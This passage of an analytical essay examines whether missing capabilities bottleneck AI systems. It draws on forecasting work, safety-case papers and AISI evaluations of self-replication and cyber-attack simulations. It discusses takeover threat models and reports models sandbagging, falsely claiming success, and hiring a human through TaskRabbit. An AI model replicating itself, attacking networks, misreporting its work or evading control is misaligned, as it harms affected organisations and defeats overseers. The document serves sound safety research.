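If the estimated 6 per cent chance of a new strategy per run is accurate, the chance of seeing at least one in the next 50 runs is about 95 per cent. But the estimate depends on how people sort strategies. Almost every run will look new if they count every difference in wording as a new strategy, but they may never see a new one if they put all forms of cheating in one group. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful a new strategy would be.

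In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study a different problem. They forecast behaviours that people can name but have not yet seen, such as a model giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for each request in a small sample, then forecast the highest chance in a much larger set.

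Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. In theory and in most of their data, its logarithm follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of requests also cuts it by a third, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance.

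Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

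They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability of a bad answer. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

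### When the system or its tools change

Both methods assume that future runs will resemble past ones. Suppose the owner watches 200 runs of a ledger agent that has no budget and estimates a 6 per cent chance of a new strategy. If the owner gives the agent a budget, it may pay a transcriber in almost every run. The 200 runs were a fair sample of the agent's behaviour without a budget, but the owner can't use them to predict what it will do with one.

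Jones and colleagues' method fails for a similar reason. Before the agent had a budget, its chance of paying a transcriber was zero for every request, so there was no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kinds of request a model receives, and that attackers may adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that forecasts will hold up after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without such a change, an unintended difference in the test environment caused their 21-fold error.

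Losing a capability is also a change of this kind. Runs in which the ledger agent reads the pages are weak evidence of what it will do when it cannot. The owner can reduce this problem by switching off the agent's reading ability and collecting 200 new runs, much as Cully and colleagues damaged their robot on purpose. The new estimate will apply until someone changes the agent or its tools.

### Whether the argument can be tested

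Sceptics object that "it will find a way you haven't thought of" is compatible with anything that happens. If a system gets round an obstacle, this confirms the claim. If it fails, supporters can say it was not yet capable enough, and if it behaves well, they can say it is hiding its abilities. *AGI Ruin* argues that a system that understands its situation can choose what to show people, so its behaviour cannot settle whether it is deceiving them. This may be true of some future system, but accepting it removes the most obvious evidence that could count against the claim.

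The bare argument also supports false conclusions. It implies that a brilliant chess player with only a king left might find some unforeseeable way to win, which the rules make impossible. People defending against a dangerous system, too, may have options that nobody has thought of, so the possibility of unknown strategies does not by itself favour the system.

This objection is right about the bare argument, but Vingean uncertainty also includes a prediction about the result. If Deep Blue had regularly lost to beginners, its strange moves would have been evidence of bad play. A claim about substitutes is testable in the same way only if it specifies the system, its goal, the missing capability, the tools and time available, and the probability of success.

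Suppose a supporter predicts that a ledger agent that cannot read will get the entries into the database in 90 per cent of runs, while a sceptic predicts 30 per cent. Each success is three times as likely under the supporter's prediction, and each failure is seven times as likely under the sceptic's. A few dozen runs would usually be enough to tell which prediction was closer. A supporter who refuses to give a number and counts either result as confirmation learns nothing from the runs.

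Forecasters could also predict the kind of means the agent will use, for example that most successful runs will involve spending money. An experimenter could ask them to list the five most likely routes with probabilities and then count how often the agent uses a route that nobody listed. Comparing weaker and stronger agents would show whether unlisted routes become more common as ability grows.

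RandomBlue suggests a further test to help distinguish an agent that is hard to predict because it plans well from one that is erratic. Before each step, forecasters could estimate the agent's chance of success and give a probability to each action it might take next. If the agent takes actions they thought unlikely and then succeeds more often than they forecast, it is probably finding good options they missed. If it succeeds less often, those actions were probably mistakes.

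Such tests are weaker evidence about systems far more capable than today's. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems will first appear in systems powerful enough to make a failure fatal, so nobody could safely collect decisive evidence about them. Results from weaker systems can still show whether substitutes become more frequent and more surprising as ability grows, but extending that trend to much stronger systems requires the same kind of assumption that fails when an agent gets a new tool. Anyone who makes a strong claim about these stronger systems should at least say which missing capabilities would stop them and why no substitute would work.

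## When a missing capability does stop the system

A missing capability stops a system when it is a bottleneck, and whether it is one depends on how capabilities combine. A courier firm short of drivers can partly compensate with bigger vans, but a firm with no vans gains nothing by hiring more drivers. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use alone.

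### Substitutes and complements

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both cases. For two inputs A and B of equal weight, output Y is

Y = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When s is very large, the inputs are interchangeable. As s approaches zero, they become like left and right shoes, useful only in pairs.

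At an elasticity of 2, the formula simplifies to Y = (½√A + ½√B)². One unit of each input produces one unit of output. If B disappears, output falls to a quarter of a unit, and quadrupling A brings it back to one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 2AB/(A + B), and output is zero without B, however much A there is.

| A | B | Output at elasticity 2 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
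| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the lower elasticity, a small amount of B helps very little. With a tenth of a unit of B, output stays below 0.2 even with unlimited A. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where Y = √(AB). Output there is still zero without any B, but a system that keeps a hundredth of B can make up for the loss with a hundred times as much A. So the difference between lacking a capability and having one that rarely works can matter a great deal.

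The same two inputs can be substitutes in one setting and complements in another. Money replaces reading skill for the ledger agent because transcribers sell that skill. If nobody alive could read the script, the agent could not buy the skill at any price. The elasticity also tends to rise when the agent has more time. Within an hour, it can use only what it already has, but within a year it could train a reading program or wait for the archive to publish a transcription.

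### Chains of steps

Many plans succeed only if every step does. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which he named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, a project with n steps is worth

Y = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value of a perfect result and each q, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the work on one step. If each q is a step's chance of success, their product is the chance that the whole plan works, provided that the steps fail independently.

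The plan can't be more reliable than its worst step, because no step's chance of success, q, exceeds 1. If the last step works one time in ten, the plan works at most 10 per cent of the time, even if every other step is perfect. Improving the other steps may then barely change the results. A four-step plan with three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 works 7 per cent of the time. Raising the weak step to 0.9 brings this to 66 per cent, so a system that has seemed harmless for years can become effective quite suddenly.

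Small error rates also compound over long plans. A 32-step plan has a 19 per cent chance of finishing if each step is 95 per cent reliable, and a 72 per cent chance if each step is 99 per cent reliable.

These figures assume one attempt at each step. If every step works half the time, a 32-step plan has about one chance in four billion of succeeding. If the system can try each step up to eight times and failures do no harm, the plan succeeds 88 per cent of the time. So defenders who cannot make any step harder may still stop the plan by noticing failed attempts and cutting the system off.

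### Several routes at once

A system with several routes fails only if all of them fail. Suppose it has five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, and can try them all. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Removing one route lowers that to 59 per cent. Sotala relies on the same arithmetic to argue that several routes to a strategic advantage should be taken seriously.

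The result is very different if all five routes need the same input, such as a particular material, and the system has only a 30 per cent chance of obtaining it. The chance of success then cannot exceed 30 per cent, however many routes there are. The table compares the two cases. In both, each route taken alone works 20 per cent of the time. In the second case, this is because the system has a 30 per cent chance of getting the input, and the route then works two times in three.

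| Routes left | Success if routes are independent (%) | Success if all need one input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 30 |
| 4 | 59 | 30 |
| 3 | 49 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Closing routes one at a time works slowly in the first case, and in the second it has little effect until few routes are left. But in the second case, removing the input that all the routes share closes them all at once, including routes nobody has listed.

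Extra routes help less when the system can't try them all. If each route has a 20 per cent chance of working, and the first failure alerts the defenders and ends the attempt, the system has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding whether it has five routes or one.

The ledger agent that cannot read has four routes left, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. If these are independent and the agent can try them all, it fails only 0.4 per cent of the time. If the archive refuses to release the scans, the agent can no longer hire a transcriber or train a reading program. It can still try the archivist's index and the printed copy, which together give it an 80 per cent chance of success. If neither of those exists, the agent cannot succeed, because it has no source for the entries.

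### Limits that intelligence might get round

People disagree about how many real limits are like the withheld scans, which no skill can replace, and how many are like the missing reading skill. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addressed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things are also scarce. He named five possible limits. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and their laws can stand in the way, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

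Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, though they may never disappear and physical laws are absolute. For example, researchers who have to wait for animal experiments might find a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. In CES terms, he thinks the elasticity of substitution is low in the short run and rises later.

His historical evidence comes largely from biology, where he credits a small number of discoveries with much of the progress. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A better search might have found that use sooner. The example shows that intelligence was scarce in one case, but it is weaker evidence about fields where researchers already know what to try and are waiting for results.

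Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a follow-up essay about risks, keeps his earlier definition of "powerful AI", which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* explains that, in his view, even this system would have to search for a way to make a room-temperature superconductor rather than simply know how.

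François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, suggests a tighter limit. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is almost perfectly round. He grants that clever people have not quite reached that point. If he is right, a system near the limit would gain little by becoming more intelligent, but it could still gain from money, speed or more copies of itself.

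In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the effects of AI systems can arrive slowly even when the systems improve quickly in the laboratory.

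Their evidence is strongest for uses that somebody has to approve. A hospital will not let a program prescribe drugs just because it scores well on a test. A power-seeking system that hires a stranger or breaks into a network does not need that kind of approval, so some of these delays would not apply to it. It would still have to wait for experiments and deliveries, and avoid attention.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems raised real donations far more effectively than professional canvassers. This counts somewhat against the prediction, though giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. The finding still suggests that people's unwillingness to help is a less dependable limit than it was.

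### How long AI will depend on people

The need for human labour may be the most important bottleneck in arguments about catastrophe. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI discuss when AI systems will stop needing human labour. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing its population after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and build and repair the robots that work in them.

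Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. He bases this on the record of machines that work in the physical world. Six years before the interview, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not common. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough of them. Humanoid robots pose harder problems, because human hands are full of touch sensors and a human body can work for decades.

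Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks their control software limits them more than their hardware does, so better AI would make existing designs useful. She also expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip production, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply.

The disagreement depends on how long robots last. If makers built 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would build about 10 million ten years from now. If each robot lasted ten years, about 20 million would then be at work. If each needed replacing after a week, only about 200,000 would be. Durability and production are complements here, so a forecast based on production alone could be wrong by a factor of 100.

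Knowledge is another possible bottleneck. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the chip industry if all its workers vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this work by then, and that a sufficiently general system could relearn the rest by trial and error. Lee is not sure that replacing workers would make a chip factory much more profitable, so he doubts that companies will have as much reason to do it.

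Lee and Cotra both see some room for substitution. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra adds that an advanced system might skip humanoid robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

Even if AI never becomes fully self-sufficient, the number of people it needs could fall. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If this number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced or willing workers might be enough for a takeover. Lee agrees that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would need far more than thousands of people, because the remaining jobs are scattered across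 places such as mines in Chile. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work that 30 million people do now, the AI would still depend on 300,000 people.

Lee's evidence better supports the claim that the physical side will take longer than its supporters expect. It is less decisive about when AI will depend on so few people that its need for them no longer protects everyone else. Neither Lee nor Cotra knows of a detailed count of the jobs for which the AI supply chain still needs people, and Cotra suggests making one and tracking how it shrinks.

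Dependence on human labour also blocks only some goals. A system needs to replace human workers if its goal is to outlast humanity, but not if its goal is to cause a disaster that it need not survive, or if it takes control and keeps people working.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers and regulators face the same issue when deciding whether a system is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and later ones to need other arguments because systems will eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities as they improve.

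*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) separates inability from control with the example of a robber and a diamond. An infant couldn't steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it, but an adult in jail might steal it if he got out. In the paper's strict sense, an inability argument has to work even if someone removes all restrictions on the system. "This program cannot copy itself because it has no internet connection" is a control argument, because it depends on someone keeping the program offline.

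Their standard inability argument starts with a red team, which lists ways the system could be used to cause harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The system must still fail these tasks after developers train it on them. Developers must also show that the training would have brought out the skill if the system had it, that the system will not gain the skill while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users.

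The comparison with the red team is where substitutes cause the most trouble. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies. A list of known strategies gives only this bound:

chance of harm ≤ K + U

Suppose tests reduce the chance that a listed strategy works to 0.1 per cent, the figure Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk. If the chance that an unlisted strategy works is 2 per cent, the upper bound on the chance that any strategy works is 2.1 per cent, and further tests of the listed strategies can't bring it below 2 per cent. The argument works only if the red team has good reason to think that its list covers nearly all the strategies, and estimates of unseen strategies can help to check this.

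The alternative is to find a bottleneck, which removes the need for a list. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a random key that is as long as the file and used only once. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text then reveals nothing about the contents except their length, so no code-breaking method can succeed, including those nobody has invented. A system might still persuade someone to hand over the key, or find a copy of the original file. The bottleneck is access to the key or the contents, so a test of code-breaking skill would be irrelevant.

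Proxy tasks can mislead for the same reason. As an illustration, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a system can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people, as a sign of whether it could survive and make money online. In the TaskRabbit test, a hired worker opened an account for GPT-4, with the evaluators' help. A system that fails such a task alone may pass it with money and a helper, so a fair test of inability has to allow for both.

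Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence of safety, but they do not expect the approach to last. A system able to do half the intellectual work in a large economy, by value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

### Testing single skills and whole outcomes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested both separate skills and complete tasks. AISI's *RepliBench* uses 20 evaluations to test four capabilities that an AI system needs for self-replication, which means spreading copies of itself across the internet. The system must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them.

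This design is meant to find bottlenecks. AISI reasons that, if it has broken the task down correctly, a model that can't do every part probably can't do the whole task. AISI does not claim that a model that can do every part would succeed.

In the first results, the best model had more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, which requires only about a 7 per cent chance per attempt. Every model failed an identity check of the kind that banks use, and AISI thought this would keep models out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped them. It also expected newer image generators to improve the results considerably. A human helper or a new tool could therefore get a model past the check without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

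According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still judged them unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access.

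An average score hides this pattern. If four stages each work 60 per cent of the time, the sequence works 13 per cent of the time. If they instead work 90, 90, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, the average is still 60 per cent, but the sequence works only 6.5 per cent of the time. For an inability argument, the score on the weakest necessary stage is more informative than the average.

Models can also fail for reasons other than inability. In *RepliBench*, some models refused tasks after noticing that the setting was simulated, and others claimed success without doing anything. A model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI checked more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, but it notes that its methods might miss some cases.

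In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks that each test a specific skill. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulation of a complete 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model was the first to finish the simulation, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

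If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, 96.3 per cent reliability at each would give a success rate of 30 per cent, and raising it to 98.4 per cent would double the success rate to 60 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested within weeks, finished 6 of 10 attempts. Real steps differ in difficulty, and ten attempts are few, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in the overall success rate.

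When a model fails early in a chain of steps, the test gives no information about the steps it never reached. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that involves industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. The newer version finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

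These networks also had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could retry freely. The results therefore show that the models could attack small, weakly defended networks once they had access, but not whether they could have done so while someone was watching.

### A network with no known way in

AISI then built a harder simulation called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The simulation comes close to directly testing whether experts know nearly all the routes an attacker could use.

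Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

A set-up error makes the result harder to interpret. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details. The test therefore shows little about whether they could have got in from outside. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also off. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the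 results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Even with these limits, the result is strong evidence against arguments that a model can't do something because experts know of no route. The reviewers had tried to close every route, and two models still found one every time they finished. The result is weaker evidence against arguments that depend on a bottleneck, such as defenders who can detect and stop an attack at its first mistake, or a network with no outside connection, because the models would also need a way past that.

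### When a finding of inability expires

A test that shows a system can't do something holds only for the tools, money and help the system had at the time, and any of these can change. For instance, developers often add software, called a scaffold, that lets a model use tools and divide up its work. According to AISI, in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a standard set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent over the best models with only a basic scaffold.

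Money can also overturn a finding that a system lacks a capability, because it buys more computation. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A developer who had tested only with the limit could have mistaken a shortage of computation for a missing skill.

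A system and a helper can together carry out a plan that each would probably fail at alone. Suppose one system has a 90 per cent chance of completing the first half of a plan and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, and another system has the opposite strengths. Each would complete the whole plan 9 per cent of the time alone, but they would succeed 81 per cent of the time if each did the half it is better at. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend assessing how systems interact as well as what each can do separately.

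Developers can guard against stronger models by keeping a margin of safety, so that the system is still far from the dangerous capability when they test it. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do cyber tasks 16 times as long as it can now, which is four doublings away. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would put the danger 32 months away. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would put it about 19 months away. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Within months, a fixed expiry date for the test results would have been too late, so developers need to repeat the tests, and to do so sooner if a new tool or a better version of the model appears.

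Some findings that a missing capability stops a system still hold when the model gets stronger. If a plan needs a rare material, better reasoning cannot supply it, so the finding holds until the system can get the material or find a route that doesn't need it. Developers can make a finding easier to check by recording which capability was missing, why every route needs it, and which changes could supply it. For the ledger agent, the owner might write that no index or printed copy exists and that the archive has not released the scans. If the archive later puts the scans online, the finding no longer holds, even if nobody has changed the agent.

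Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking safety cases and to withdraw approval when new evidence undermines one. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, train it further or give it new tools. An inability argument for such a model has to cover any tools or training people may add for as long as copies remain in use.
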